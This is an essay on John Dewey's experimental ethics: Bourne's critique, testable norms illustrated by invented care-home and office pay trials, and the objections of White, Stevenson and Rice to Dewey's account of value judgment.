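Randolph Bourne, an American essayist, had admired Dewey but turned against him in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War and Dewey supported the war in *The New Republic*. In *Conscience and Intelligence in War* (1917), Bourne complained that Dewey had written about conscientious objectors and ignored opponents of the war who were trying to be realistic. That October he attacked Dewey's philosophy itself in *Twilight of Idols* (1917).

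Part of Bourne's attack relies on a principle that Dewey would defend twenty years later, that an end should be judged together with its means. Bourne accused Dewey of assuming that a country could use the technique of war without the mob fanaticism, injustice and hatred that go with it. On this charge, Dewey had picked out the result he wanted, a more democratic world, and overlooked what else war normally produces. Bourne also asked how people who thought the war too strong to prevent could expect it to be weak enough to control. These criticisms count against Dewey's judgment in 1917 but not against his method, because Bourne relied on the same principle in making them.

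Bourne's other charge does concern the method. He described a generation of young college graduates who had learned from Dewey how to fit means to ends and were now organising the war with great efficiency, "accepting with little question the ends as announced from above". They had no clear idea of what kind of society they wanted. Bourne admitted that Dewey had always meant people to start from values, but he blamed an "unhappy ambiguity" in Dewey's account of how people create values, which made it easy to assume that any activity was worthwhile so long as it achieved its ends. He argued that people who try only to adjust to their situation will never get beyond it, and that they need a vision as well as a technique.

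The young administrators had learned only half of what Dewey taught. They took victory as fixed and looked for the best means to it, which he thought irrational. A person who followed the whole method would have asked what sacrifices winning would require and what it would lead to, and might have changed her mind about the aim. So the method does not favour ends just because they already prevail.

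Bourne's account of where new values come from also does not seem very different from Dewey's. Bourne placed his hopes in malcontents, people moved by "irritation at things as they are", and Dewey likewise thought that people form new aims when something is wrong. But Dewey wanted people to turn the irritation into a definite problem that they could solve. Bourne feared that they would settle for problems they already knew how to solve, and he wanted them to imagine something better than their circumstances seemed to allow.

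Bourne was right that it is easy to apply the method to means and leave the aim unexamined. Working out means is a job with training, colleagues and visible results, and an administrator can do it well for years without having to examine the aim. Her superiors may not welcome it if she does. Bourne thought Dewey's philosophy had worked best in schools because schools are unusually easy to change and the people who run them want to improve them. There was less room for questions in wartime. *The Seven Arts*, the magazine that published *Twilight of Idols*, closed with that issue. According to Reiko Maekawa, who translated the essay into Japanese, it closed mainly because its financial backer disliked its writers' opposition to the war.

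Bourne wanted the war's liberal supporters, who said that the war was advancing democracy, to name the gains, show them "inch by inch", and explain how they would keep them. This would have made it harder to skip the second half of the method, judging the aim together with its means, because anyone could have compared the gains with the losses while the war was still going on. A policy of winning first and defining the aims afterwards would put off that comparison until the country had suffered the losses.

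## Stating the norm so that it can fail, and trying it

People who propose a norm should say what they expect to happen if others act on it, clearly enough that they could turn out to be wrong. Bourne wanted the war's supporters to be just as definite.

### The form of a testable norm

Suppose the office with the pay problem adopts the norm "Be fair about pay". Nobody will object, but the norm can't be tested, because if experienced employees keep leaving, the managers can always say that people have not been fair enough. "Publish the pay range for each job" is more definite, but it still leaves out what publishing the ranges is supposed to achieve.

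A norm that people can test has this form:

> If we act on N in conditions C, consequences K will follow, and those concerned will approve K on reflection.

N is the norm. The formula is Dewey's form for value judgments, with conditions added because he wrote in *The Construction Of Good* that a moral law tells people how to respond "when specified conditions present themselves". Pamental (2000), in *The Structure of Dewey's Scientific Ethics*, gives a similar formula, which mentions the situation, the circumstances, the end and the action most likely to succeed. Christine McCarthy, another writer on Dewey, had offered "x is better than y" as an example of a moral hypothesis. Pamental objects that this leaves out too much, because to investigate the claim, people need to know what end x is supposed to serve better than y, and in what circumstances.

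In an invented example, a care home has two wings with 30 residents each. Residents go out when they like, and some fall. The managers propose the norm "no outings without an escort" and decide to try it on one wing for three months. They predict that outdoor falls on that wing will halve, and that 20 of its 30 residents will think fewer falls are worth giving up unescorted outings.

The managers should also state the conditions under which the norm applies. They intend it for a home where a resident who wants to go out can get an escort within a reasonable time. If she can't, the norm amounts to a ban on going out.

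The prediction can fail in more than one way. If falls do not halve, the managers were wrong about causes and can look for another way to prevent falls. If falls halve but the residents think they have given up too much, the managers were right about causes but wrong about what the residents would value, so enforcing the norm more effectively would make things worse. If escorts were never available, the managers have not yet tried the norm they had in mind.

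Someone who wants to save a norm can easily use the words "on reflection" to dismiss anyone who disapproves, by saying that they have not reflected enough. The managers should therefore decide in advance whom to ask, when to ask them, and what to tell them first. The figure of 20 is somewhat arbitrary, and another manager might want more, because the norm restricts even the residents who vote against it. But once the managers have named a figure, they can't decide afterwards that they had hoped for a lower one.

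### Regret, complaint and disapproval

Dewey thought that evidence about whether people should approve of a result comes from at least three sources. He set out this view in "Three Independent Factors in Morals", a lecture to the French Philosophical Society in Paris in November 1930. *Dewey's Independent Factors in Moral Action* (Fesmire, 2020) reconstructs the argument from the lecture, an unpublished typescript and a student's notes on a course Dewey taught in 1926.

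According to Dewey, philosophers had built three types of moral theory, each on a different fact about human life. Greek philosophers started from people's desires, and from how they learn by experience which ones are worth satisfying, and made the good the central idea. Roman and German philosophers started from the claims that others, such as children, friends and fellow citizens, make on us, and made duty central. British moralists such as David Hume and Adam Smith started from the way people praise and blame one another's conduct, and made virtue central. Each school then tried to derive the other two ideas from its own, but Dewey thought none of these derivations worked.

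Fesmire tells a story about his young son, who was happily picking flowers in a public garden until his parents told him to stop. At the time, the boy saw only an arbitrary restriction. A few years later he thought it had been reasonable, and later still he wanted to help the garden flourish. The demand had become something he wanted for himself, but his parents would have been wrong to tell him on the day that he already wanted it. In the discussion after the lecture, Dewey conceded that he had exaggerated the differences between the factors for the sake of argument.

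Each source can supply its own evidence that a norm has failed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson connects these sources with the standpoints of the person acting, the people who make claims on her, and observers. In the care home, a resident who welcomed the escorts may come to regret it when she finds that she misses walking to the shop alone more than she feared falling. Another resident may complain that the staff have no right to keep her in, even if she seldom goes out and misses nothing. A visitor may disapprove of how curtly the nurses have begun to refuse people, although no resident has mentioned it.

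Because the sources are independent, people cannot infer from one what they would learn from another. If the managers ask residents only whether they are content, they may never hear the complaint about rights and will probably not hear about the nurses' manners.

A manager may suspect that a resident complains only because she dislikes change. Anderson points out that this suspicion is also a hypothesis people can test. The manager could make sure the resident gets an escort promptly whenever she asks. If she still complains after a month, delays were not her reason, and he should take more seriously what she has been telling him.

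### Whether Dewey was a consequentialist

In its simplest form, consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Dewey was more or less a consequentialist in the first edition of *Ethics* (1908), a textbook he wrote with James Tufts, but he had given up that position by the revised edition of 1932. Fesmire reports that in a 1933 letter Dewey described his position in the first edition as a "socialized utilitarianism". It is natural to take Dewey for a consequentialist because he wanted people to test norms by their consequences.

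Pamental offers three reasons for not reading the mature Dewey as a consequentialist. The first is that consequences, duty and character are independent considerations. The second is Dewey's argument that people cannot calculate the pleasures an act will bring, since these depend too much on circumstances. If they count only the pleasures that belong to the nature of the act, they are using the agent's existing character as their standard. The third is that Dewey refused to separate conduct from character. For example, whether someone who leaves a baby in the bathwater is neglectful or homicidal depends on what she intends.

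The arguments about pleasure and character work mainly against Jeremy Bentham, who proposed adding up pleasures and pains. Other consequentialists need not measure pleasure, and they can count an act's effects on the agent's character among its consequences. The independence of the three factors is a better reason. Anderson explains why Dewey did not think people could define the right as whatever promotes the good of society. A person will accept a conception of society's good only if it gives her own claims a reasonable place, and she already needs some idea of what is right to judge whether it does.

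Suppose that 29 residents on the trial wing liked having escorts, and that the thirtieth walked well and hated it. If the managers add up everyone's satisfaction, her objection is outweighed. On Dewey's view they still have to answer her claim, perhaps by exempting her. Fesmire gives the example of a university department, which can sometimes make its members happier overall by dividing the work less fairly. Dewey did not think a theorist could say in advance whether the department should prefer happiness or fairness.

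A sophisticated consequentialist could count unfairness as a bad consequence in itself and weigh it with the others. He would then differ from Dewey mainly over whether the consequences share a common scale. Dewey thought they did not, and said that a person in a moral situation "has to manage forces with no common denominator". The drawback is that, although the managers learn from Dewey to look for complaints as well as satisfaction, they do not learn how much one well-founded complaint counts against 29 contented residents, and two conscientious managers could disagree about it.

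### Rules and principles

Dewey distinguished rules, which prescribe actions, from principles, which identify what to consider before deciding. Spector (2007), in *Dewey and Dancy and the Moral Authority of Rules*, quotes Dewey and Tufts's description of a principle as "a tool for analyzing a special situation". "No outings without an escort" is a rule, while "Before restricting a resident, weigh the danger to her against what she would lose" is a principle. Two nurses who follow this principle may disagree about whether a particular resident can safely go to the shop.

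Dewey distrusted fixed rules because nobody can list their exceptions in advance. Anderson's example is the commandment against killing. Most people allow killing in self-defence, but then they have to decide what counts as self-defence in a war, where bystanders also die. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey argued that people who believe in fixed rules ought to admire casuistry, the much-mocked practice of working out how general rules apply to every kind of case. If the rules are certain, people still need some such procedure to make particular decisions certain too.

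Dewey found more use for principles, including one that Immanuel Kant had meant to be independent of consequences. Kant held that people should act only on motives they could will to be a universal law. Dewey thought that anyone who follows this advice does consider consequences, and more broadly than usual, because she has to imagine everyone doing what she proposes to do. Imagining this guards her against excusing the act as "just this once".

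A rule is easier to test than a principle. The managers can check whether anyone has followed the rule by counting unescorted outings. If things go badly under a principle, its defenders can blame the judgment of whoever applied it. But a principle can still fail if people who rely on it keep overlooking something that matters. For example, nurses who weigh only the danger to the resident may forget the driver who has to swerve when she steps into the road. Dewey called principles "methods of inquiry and forecast which require verification by the event", and such overlooked consequences are part of the verification. Still, people will usually want a rule for a trial, even if they hope to end up with a principle.

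Spector thinks Dewey gave rules too little authority. His example is the building code, which specifies how wide exits must be and how well a structure must resist earthquakes. An architect may think of something better for a particular building. But an emergency may come decades later, when the occupants and rescue crews know nothing of her reasoning and expect an ordinary building. Her unconventional exits will probably not save anyone, and if she makes everything stronger than the code requires, she uses resources that could do more good elsewhere. Spector concludes that she does better to treat the code as binding.

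Dewey could accept this, since Spector argues from the consequences of treating the code as binding. But people then have to be clear about which norm they are testing. An escort rule that any nurse can waive is a different norm from one that nobody can waive. The managers might find that the first works well and the second badly, or the reverse if nurses waive the rule whenever they are busy.

### Trying the norm in imagination

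Before imposing the norm on anyone, the managers can imagine what would happen if they did. Dewey called this dramatic rehearsal and made it the core of his account of deliberation in *Human Nature and Conduct*. When something blocks a person's habits, several inclinations arise at once and hold one another back. She imagines acting on each in turn and is attracted or put off by what she pictures happening. Dewey compares her to someone planning a voyage, who keeps deliberating while she pictures rocks and gales and sets out once she pictures open sea and a good wind.

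Dewey offered this as an alternative to the utilitarian picture, in which a person deliberates by calculating future pleasures and pains. On his account, she starts with more preferences than she can satisfy. By imagining what acting on each would lead to, she may find a course that satisfies most of them, though usually in an altered form. A manager who wants residents to be both safe and free might begin with the idea of locking the front door and arrive in this way at the idea of escorts.

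Rehearsal comes first because it is safe. Dewey wrote that "an act overtly tried out is irrevocable," but a person can take back an act she has only imagined. The manager can imagine a fire behind the locked door and decide not to lock it before anyone is put at risk.

She can also rehearse the norm from different people's standpoints. She might imagine being a resident who puts on her coat and then waits forty minutes for a nurse, or a nurse who has to choose between walking a resident to the shop and helping someone in the bathroom. Either scene would give her a reason to check, before the trial begins, how many escorts the home can spare.

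But what people can imagine is limited by what they know. Dewey wrote that even a reasonable decision may be mistaken because data are lacking. The managers do not know how often residents will ask for an escort, or how many will be too proud to ask, and they will not find out by thinking harder. A resident may also be wrong about herself. She may sincerely predict that she won't mind company and discover on the third walk that she does.

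People also rehearse in their own favour. Dewey observed that they dwell on the consequences they hope for and do not give the others "half a chance to develop in thought". This bias grows stronger the more firmly they have fixed on an end. If a relative has just threatened to sue over a broken hip, the managers will vividly picture the next fall but hardly picture a resident's dull afternoon.

For these reasons, rehearsal can rule out bad norms but cannot establish good ones. Dewey also warned against enjoying reflection so much that one becomes afraid to decide. The managers could spend another year imagining how residents and nurses would respond, but people would keep falling in the meantime.

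### Setting up a trial

In *The Construction Of Good*, Dewey answered people who feared that experiments in morals would mean abandoning all standards. He wrote that ideas and existing knowledge guide the people conducting an experiment, so it is not "random and aimless action". People who test a norm face much the same choices as other experimenters.

They have to decide how many people to include. A small trial harms fewer people if the norm is bad, but they also learn less from it. Thirty residents will have only a handful of falls in three months, whatever the managers do. Some norms cannot be tried on a small scale. A country cannot test driving on the left by asking a tenth of its drivers to do it, and a firm could not realistically publish its pay ranges to only half the office.

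They should also ask how much they could undo. The managers can repeal the escort rule in a day, but they can't give a woman of 88 back three months, and by then she may have lost the strength to walk to the shop. The staff may change too. Welchman notes that actions can strengthen some of a person's dispositions and weaken others, so nurses who spend a winter refusing requests may go on refusing them after the rule has gone. It is therefore sensible to set a date on which the trial ends unless someone makes a case for continuing, and to agree on what would make the managers stop sooner.

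Without the second wing for comparison, they could not tell whether falls had dropped because of the escorts or because of a dry autumn. They should choose the trial wing by tossing a coin. If they chose the wing that had just had the most falls, they would credit the norm with an improvement that was likely anyway, since an unusually bad quarter tends to be followed by a better one.

Before they begin, the managers need to write down what would count as failure, including harms they do not expect. They have set targets for falls and approval, but no limit on how far outings may drop.

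Finally, they have to keep enough records to distinguish a bad norm from a good one badly carried out, noting each request for an escort, how long the resident waited, and whether she went. Otherwise people can blame the staff for a result they dislike, or ignore how the staff achieved one they like.

### The care-home trial

Here are the invented results. Each figure covers one quarter.

| | Trial wing, before | Trial wing, after | Other wing, before | Other wing, after |
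|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outings | 150 | 40 | 150 | 145 |
| Outdoor falls | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Falls per 100 outings | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.4 |

Nine of the 30 residents on the trial wing say that the trade was worth it. One resident complains in writing.

Judged only by the number of falls, the managers have succeeded. They predicted that falls would halve, and falls dropped by two-thirds, while the number in the other wing hardly changed. But outings dropped even more, from about five per resident each quarter to a little more than one. The managers recorded two falls, but at the old rate of 4 falls per 100 outings, 40 outings would lead to between one and two even without an escort.

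So there is no sign that escorts made outings safer. The residents fell less because they went out less. The managers had presumably expected the escort to take a resident's arm when she stumbled. If they had included this in their prediction, they would have known to compare falls per outing, and the drop from six to two would not have looked like a success.

They can't conclude that escorts are useless either, because the numbers are too small. If the norm made no difference and each of the eight falls was equally likely to happen in either quarter, two or fewer would still happen in the second quarter about one time in seven. The rate per outing is even less certain. With two falls in 40 outings, the true rate could plausibly be anything from less than 1 per cent to about 17 per cent. Steady walkers may also have given up going out rather than wait for a nurse, so that frail people made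 most of the 40 outings. In that case the escorts may have prevented some falls.

But the drop in outings is too large to be explained by chance. Residents on the trial wing took 110 fewer, while those on the other wing took five fewer. With only one wing in each group, the managers cannot rule out some other cause on the trial wing, such as a broken lift or an unfriendly new nurse, though either would be easy to check.

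They were also wrong about what residents would think. They needed 20 to say that the trade was worth it and got nine. They had asked everyone on the wing, so an unrepresentative sample can't explain the result. The true number may be even lower, since some residents may have told the staff what they thought the staff wanted to hear. The single written complaint is a poor guide to how many were unhappy, since 21 residents did not say the trade was worth it and 20 of those wrote nothing. Its content may still be useful. If the writer reports that she asked for an escort on six mornings and got one on the seventh, the managers will know to look into how escorts are provided.

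What the managers should do next depends on why residents stopped going out. If residents asked for escorts and could not get them, the trial did not meet the condition that escorts be available. The managers could run it again with more staff, or admit that they cannot afford the staff the norm requires, which is a reason to give it up in this home, though not necessarily in others. If escorts were available but residents preferred staying in to going out with one, the problem is the norm itself, and hiring more escorts would not help.

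### Norms that nobody should put to trial

Treating norms as hypotheses can seem alarming because it may imply that someone should test the ban on torture. Anderson reports Dewey's view that people do not know the consequences of trials they have not performed, and so may always be missing a better way of living. An official could cite this view in proposing to torture a few prisoners for three months and use others as a comparison group.

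Dewey's method lets people learn about a norm from its consequences without arranging for someone to break it, just as doctors learned that smoking causes lung cancer without ordering anyone to smoke. History contains many trials that nobody designed. Governments have tortured people for centuries, and survivors and historians have described the results. The labour arrangements that followed the end of slavery are another example. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey wrote that a long record of this kind has given many principles "a well earned prestige", and that to disregard them lightly is "the height of foolishness".

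The official's trial would also fail in rehearsal. He knows beforehand that the prisoner will object and that she will be right to. He cannot undo what he does to her. He would need to train people to torture, and they would still have the habit of torturing after the three months ended.

The worry is harder to answer in an emergency where torturing one prisoner seems likely to save many people. If officials may weigh consequences, the ban on torture looks weakest when it matters most. But Dewey's account of bias gives them a reason to distrust their own weighing, since they would be frightened, hurried and probably acting in secret. Dewey named "just this once" and secrecy as forces at work in every passionate desire. In *Beyond Moral Fundamentalism*, Fesmire (2018) says Dewey recognised that deliberation can lead people to rationalise what they already want to do. He adds that the British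 philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe put the point far more succinctly when she defended an absolute prohibition on murdering the innocent.

Spector's argument about building codes applies here too. The norm to evaluate is "do not torture, and do not let officials decide when to make an exception". An official who believes he has found a justified exception is in a worse position than the architect with a better idea for an exit, because he has less time to check his reasoning and more reason to deceive himself. People could adopt the stricter norm on Dewey's grounds and refuse to reopen it case by case.

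Anscombe would not have been satisfied with this. Someone who holds the ban absolutely believes that torture would be wrong even if the record had turned out differently, and that anyone who waits for evidence has already misunderstood. Dewey can partly agree, because the prisoner's claim not to be tortured does not depend on a calculation of benefits, so a net benefit would not cancel it. But he also denied that claims, desires or approvals have automatic authority over one another, so he could not guarantee that the prisoner's claim would prevail in every imaginable case. Someone who finds that unacceptable can exempt the ban from the method and still use the method for escorts and pay ranges, where mistakes are tolerable.

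## Judging the result and revising the norm

When a trial ends, people have to decide whether the result justifies keeping the norm. Suppose the office has now published each job's pay range for a year. Fewer experienced employees have left, and most staff say they like the arrangement. Dewey would have treated this liking as a reason to look further, because people can like an arrangement that is bad for them.

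### Satisfying and satisfactory

A person who says that a result satisfies her reports how she finds it now. Dewey wrote in *The Construction Of Good* that if she calls it satisfactory, she judges that it "will do", and so predicts how it will serve her later. The employees may be satisfied with the pay ranges because the top figures look generous, but the ranges aren't satisfactory if the firm has quietly decided never to pay anyone the top figure.

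Dewey pointed out that English has many pairs of words such as desired and desirable, admired and admirable, or blamed and blameworthy. We use the first word in each pair to report what people have felt or done, and the second to judge whether the thing merits it. A judgment of the second kind takes knowledge of causes. In his pair "eaten" and "edible", for example, the fact that someone ate and enjoyed a mushroom doesn't show that it is edible, because it may still poison them.

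A weakness of the example is that "edible" means only that people can safely eat a thing, not that they should, whereas "desirable" means that they have good reason to desire it. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill had run into similar trouble when he argued that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that it is visible is that people see it. Dewey did not repeat Mill's argument, since he denied that people's desires settle whether a thing is desirable. But he still had to explain how knowledge of consequences can show what people should desire, and not only what they can desire.

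Dewey also thought that people could not leave desire out of judgments of value. *The Desired and the Desirable in Dewey's Ethics* (1963) attributes to him the view that everything desirable is desired, although not everything desired is desirable. Taken literally, this view cannot be right for a norm nobody has tried. Before the firm published the pay ranges, perhaps no employee wanted it to, and some may have given up wanting fair pay. It would be odd to say that publishing the ranges became desirable only when someone started to want it. The form Dewey usually gives value judgments avoids this difficulty because it concerns what people will value once they have acted.

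Anderson's account of taste in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests how much people need to know before they call something satisfactory. A novice and a connoisseur may like the same thing, but the connoisseur can also explain what she likes about it, and she has enough experience of similar things to be confident that nothing she has yet to learn would put her off. The employees are in the connoisseur's position if they still want the pay ranges after living with them through a round of hiring and a round of raises.

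### From consequences to a judgment of worth

Dewey did not set out his reasoning as a numbered argument, but for the office it would go roughly like this:

1. Since the firm published the pay ranges, fewer experienced employees have left.
2. Publishing the ranges is the reason. Another branch of the firm kept pay secret and lost as many people as before.
3. Publishing the ranges also had costs. Managers spend more time explaining salaries, and some employees are embarrassed to find themselves near the bottom of their range.
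4. The people concerned know all this and, having thought about it, would rather keep the ranges public than go back.
5. Nothing suggests that they will change their minds as further consequences appear.
6. The result is therefore satisfactory.
7. So the firm should go on publishing the ranges.

People can investigate the first five claims like any other question of fact, although the fourth and fifth are about people's attitudes. Dewey would say that "should" was there from the start, even though the word appears only at the end. The people in the office began by asking what the firm should do about losing its experienced staff, and they looked into the consequences to answer that question. Anderson explains that, for Dewey, people make value judgments as part of deciding what to do, not just to describe the world.

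Critics in the 1940s attacked different steps of this reasoning. White objected to the conclusion that the firm should do anything. Stevenson doubted that people who know the same facts would share a preference, and Rice asked what kind of evidence anyone has of people's preferences.

### White's objection and Hook's reply

The American philosopher Morton White made his objection in "Value and Obligation in Dewey and Lewis" (1949). He took Dewey to mean that a thing is desirable if people desire it under suitable conditions, such as knowing its causes and effects. White compared this with how people judge colour. A coat may look brown under a street lamp, but it is red if it looks red in daylight to people with normal sight. This is a sound test of colour, but it establishes only a fact about the coat and gives nobody an obligation to see it as red. White argued that adding suitable conditions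 to "desired" likewise produces only another fact about what people desire.

Dewey had invited the objection by writing in *The Construction of Good* that a judgment about what people should desire has "de jure and not merely de facto quality", meaning that it has authority over what they do next. White thought no description of people's desires could have such authority, however carefully it specified the conditions.

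According to *Dewey and White on Value, Obligation, and Practical Judgment* (Sinclair, 2014), White objected that Dewey needed an empirical definition of moral judgments, and that no such definition could preserve what makes them obligations. On this reading, White was not accusing Dewey of trying to derive an "ought" from an "is".

White's article also criticised C. I. Lewis, another American pragmatist. In *A review of Morton White's criticisms concerning Clarence Irving Lewis' theory*, Sánchez García (2017) explains that Lewis agreed with Dewey that judgments of value are empirical, but denied that "empirical facts alone" could settle what is right and just. White considered this distinction an improvement on Dewey. But Lewis recognised only knowledge of facts and knowledge of what follows from the meanings of words, so White concluded that he had to treat moral statements either as true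 by definition or as not knowledge at all.

Sánchez García replies that White overlooked the word "alone". On her reading, Lewis thought that people judge what is right by combining facts with principles they have adopted for practical reasons and could revise. A defender of Dewey could say the same of the people in the office. They might reach their conclusion from the facts and the principle that an employer owes its staff an honest account of their pay, and they could examine that principle on another occasion. This defense gives up on defining "ought" in terms of what people desire, but Dewey's method does not need such a definition.

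Sidney Hook, a former student of Dewey's, defended him differently in "The Desirable and Emotive in Dewey's Ethics" (1950). Hook thought White had considered judgments of desirability apart from the situations in which people make them. People ask whether something is desirable when they have a problem and must decide what to do. On Hook's account, it is desirable if they still want it after reflecting on its causes and consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sidney Hook*, his broader aim was to show that a naturalistic ethics could give moral decisions an objective basis. He defended this view against both religious absolutists and emotivists.

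Hook's point holds even for colours. An electrician who has to cut a red wire and not a brown one may need a lamp to tell them apart in bad light. Which wire is red is only a matter of fact, but it settles which one she should cut, because her job is already to cut the red one. Similarly, the employees' considered preference settles what the firm should do if the firm is already looking for an arrangement that its employees can accept.

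But the owners may not be looking for one. They may want low wages, in which case the employees' preference gives the owners no reason to act. People usually think an obligation binds a person whether or not she shares the aim it serves, and Hook's reply does not explain how it could.

Sinclair thinks White was wrong to treat Dewey's view as a failed theory of obligation. On Sinclair's reading, Dewey's practical judgments are directives for dealing with trouble, and people can be mistaken in making them. He adds that White assumed a separation between describing and prescribing that Dewey rejected. This is a persuasive account of what Dewey meant by a value judgment. But a directive for solving the employees' problem gives the owners no reason to act on it.

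Dewey had the beginnings of a better answer by 1930, when he argued that the good and the right are independent. Anderson points out that the right, as Dewey understood it, includes an authoritative demand, which the good does not. Dewey traced such demands to the claims people make on one another. On this view, the owners' obligation comes from their employees' claim to an honest account of their pay, even if the owners would rather not give one.

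White's objection is therefore strongest against Dewey's 1929 theory, if Dewey meant "desirable" to cover obligation as well. To attack the later theory, White would have to argue that it is also just a fact that the employees make a claim. White would have a point, because people make unreasonable claims and someone has to judge which ones are binding. Dewey would want people to test that judgment like any other, but he had no argument that would persuade an owner who recognised no claims at all.

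White maintained the objection in *Desire and Desirability* (1996), which answers a reply by Dewey that was published only after Dewey's death.

### Stevenson's objection

Charles L. Stevenson, who developed emotivism in detail in *Ethics and Language* (1944), distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two people disagree in belief if one thinks public pay ranges reduce resignations and the other doesn't. They disagree in attitude if one favours publishing the ranges and the other opposes it.

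Stevenson granted that people's attitudes often differ because their beliefs do, so evidence may end the whole dispute, but he saw no guarantee that it would. The owners and the employees might agree on every consequence of publishing the ranges, including how much wages would rise, and still disagree because the employees want higher wages and the owners don't. If so, nobody can truthfully say that "the people concerned" prefer to keep the ranges public, since only some of them do.

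Dewey replied to Stevenson in "Ethical Subject-Matter and Language" (1945). He agreed that people use moral statements to influence one another, but denied that this use gives the statements an emotive meaning in addition to their factual one. He thought Stevenson had confused what people use a statement for with what it is about. A doctor who warns someone that a mushroom is poisonous wants to stop him from eating it, but she is still talking about the mushroom. Feelings can be among the facts that a moral statement is about, and people can investigate them along with the other facts.

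This may be right about the meaning of moral statements, but it does not remove the doubt about agreement. Two people can agree that a mushroom is poisonous even if one wants to avoid it and the other wants to poison someone with it.

Welchman sets out a broader argument that Dewey made against such views. If values were only feelings, people could not disagree about them, criticise them with reasons, or be in real doubt about what they value, yet people do all three. The argument works against a crude emotivism but less well against Stevenson, who had an account of moral disagreement and could describe a person in doubt as someone whose attitudes conflict.

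Dewey's better reply is that trying a norm can change how people value its consequences. Owners and employees who agree on a forecast have only imagined what it describes, but after a year's trial they have lived with it. An owner who dreaded publishing the pay ranges may discover that his employees trust him more, and that he likes being trusted. Experience can thus end a disagreement that even complete agreement about the forecast would not have settled. It can also make one worse, since the owner may dislike the new arrangement even more than he expected.

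Stevenson's objection refutes the claim that inquiry must bring people to agree, but not the more modest claim that people can correct their attitudes by learning the consequences of acting on them. When they have done so and still disagree, they have to bargain, vote or let someone else decide. They can investigate what each method would lead to, but they should not claim that everyone concerned approved the outcome.

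James Gouinlock, a later defender of Dewey, argued in 1978 that White and Stevenson had fundamentally misinterpreted what Dewey meant by moral deliberation, as reported in *Dewey's Theory of Moral (and Political) Deliberation Unfiltered* (Ralston, 2010). According to Sánchez García, Gouinlock also thought that their criticisms had helped give pragmatism its long reputation as a defective philosophy. However, Stevenson's point about agreement does not depend on how Dewey understood deliberation, because people may deliberate exactly as Dewey described and still end up wanting different things.

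### Rice and the evidence of feeling

The American philosopher Philip Blair Rice argued with Dewey about objectivity in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1943. Rice agreed that anyone can investigate a thing's causes and effects. But he thought people also judge its value by how it feels to them, and that only the person who has a feeling can observe it directly. If an employee feels humiliated by the published pay ranges, only he can observe that humiliation directly. If his feeling is evidence about the norm, some of the evidence for value judgments is subjective.

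According to Eames, Dewey answered with the example of a toothache. The pain is centred in one body, say John Smith's, and so is Smith's knowledge of it. Some philosophers had taken this as proof that what Smith observes is itself private. Dewey thought it proved only where the events take place. A dentist can look for the cause of Smith's pain and may learn things about it that Smith doesn't know.

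The humiliated employee may also be wrong about the cause of his feeling. He may blame the pay ranges for a humiliation that began when his manager passed him over for promotion, and a colleague may realise this before he does. But Rice was right that the managers need the employee's own report, because they might notice that he has started eating lunch at his desk and never guess why. They should ask him how he feels, take his answer seriously, and then check whether the pay ranges are the cause.

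Eames thought Dewey had left the relation between feeling and judgment unclear. If liking a thing and judging it are separate, Dewey has to explain how the judgment is constrained by the liking it began with. If they differ only in degree, either judgment is reduced to feeling or all experience becomes thought, and Dewey wanted to avoid both results. Eames believed that other parts of Dewey's philosophy could supply an answer. Dewey had sharply separated liking and judging in his main works, but in a 1949 footnote he admitted that some of his earlier writings had separated them too much, and he now called them phases in one development.

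The concession makes Rice's objection easier to answer. Most adults' likings already contain some judgment. An employee who likes the pay ranges probably likes them partly because he thinks they are fair, so his liking is some evidence in their favour. Rice's objection is therefore stronger against what Dewey wrote in 1929, that reports of past likings in themselves "make no claims", than against his position in 1949.

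### The choices after a trial

Once people have judged the result, they can keep the norm, narrow it, replace it, or go back and redescribe the problem.

People should keep a norm if it did what they predicted and they would choose it again knowing its drawbacks. They should also record why they kept it and the conditions under which it worked, since otherwise their successors may follow it long after those conditions have gone. If a trial is too small or too badly run to show whether the norm works, as with the care home's two recorded falls, people can extend the trial, but they shouldn't report that the norm has passed.

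Narrowing a norm makes sense when it works in some cases and does harm in others. If only one person in the office does a certain job, publishing a narrow pay range for it nearly reveals that person's salary. The firm could exempt jobs that fewer than five people hold. But people can also protect a norm from ever failing by adding an exception whenever something goes wrong. To guard against this, they can treat each exception as a prediction of its own. If the firm is right that lack of privacy caused the complaints from people in the small jobs, the exemption should stop those complaints, and everyone else should benefit as much as before.

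People should replace a norm when another would deal with the problem better. According to Anderson, Dewey's standard is comparative, so a norm with obvious faults may still be the best anyone has thought of. People can easily make this comparison unfairly. After a year, the employees know what is annoying about published pay ranges, but they haven't experienced the problems of letting staff set one another's salaries. They should also ask what would probably go wrong with the new norm, and try it on the same terms.

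The last possibility is that the norm worked as planned but the trouble remained. Suppose nearly everyone in the office now thinks the pay is fair, but experienced employees still leave because they see no prospect of promotion. Better pay ranges would not help, because the firm was wrong about why people were leaving.

People can also redescribe a problem to hide a failure. If resignations continue, the managers could announce that the aim had always been to make hiring easier, which the published ranges have done. Dewey judged success relative to people's descriptions of their problems, so he has to allow people to change those descriptions, and the managers could exploit this. The firm should therefore keep a record of the original complaint and ask the people who made it whether anyone has dealt with it. Adopting a new aim may be sensible, but the managers should still admit that they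 did not achieve the old one.

### Why "provisional" does not mean "weakly held"

Even a norm that people could improve may be worth leaving alone, because people plan around norms. An employee may take out a mortgage because her firm's pay scale provides for a raise every year, and if the firm abolishes the scale, she may lose her house. If the firm changed the scale often, nobody could plan around it. Frequent changes would also keep the firm from seeing all of the scale's effects, because some, such as whether people are willing to take on harder work, may take years to appear.

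Changing a norm takes time and effort too. Suppose a new pay scale would save managers two hours of argument a month but take 60 hours to introduce. If the firm usually revises its pay scale every two years, the new scale would save only 48 hours before the next revision, so the firm would lose 12 hours by adopting it, even though it is better than the present one. Dewey's method can take this into account, because the time and effort needed to change a norm are among the consequences of changing it.

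Reliance is a weaker argument for keeping a norm that harms people. The owners relied on pay secrecy when they budgeted for low wages, and they could have cited that reliance as a reason never to end the secrecy. In such cases reliance seldom justifies letting the harm continue, though it usually justifies giving people notice or compensating those who planned in good faith.

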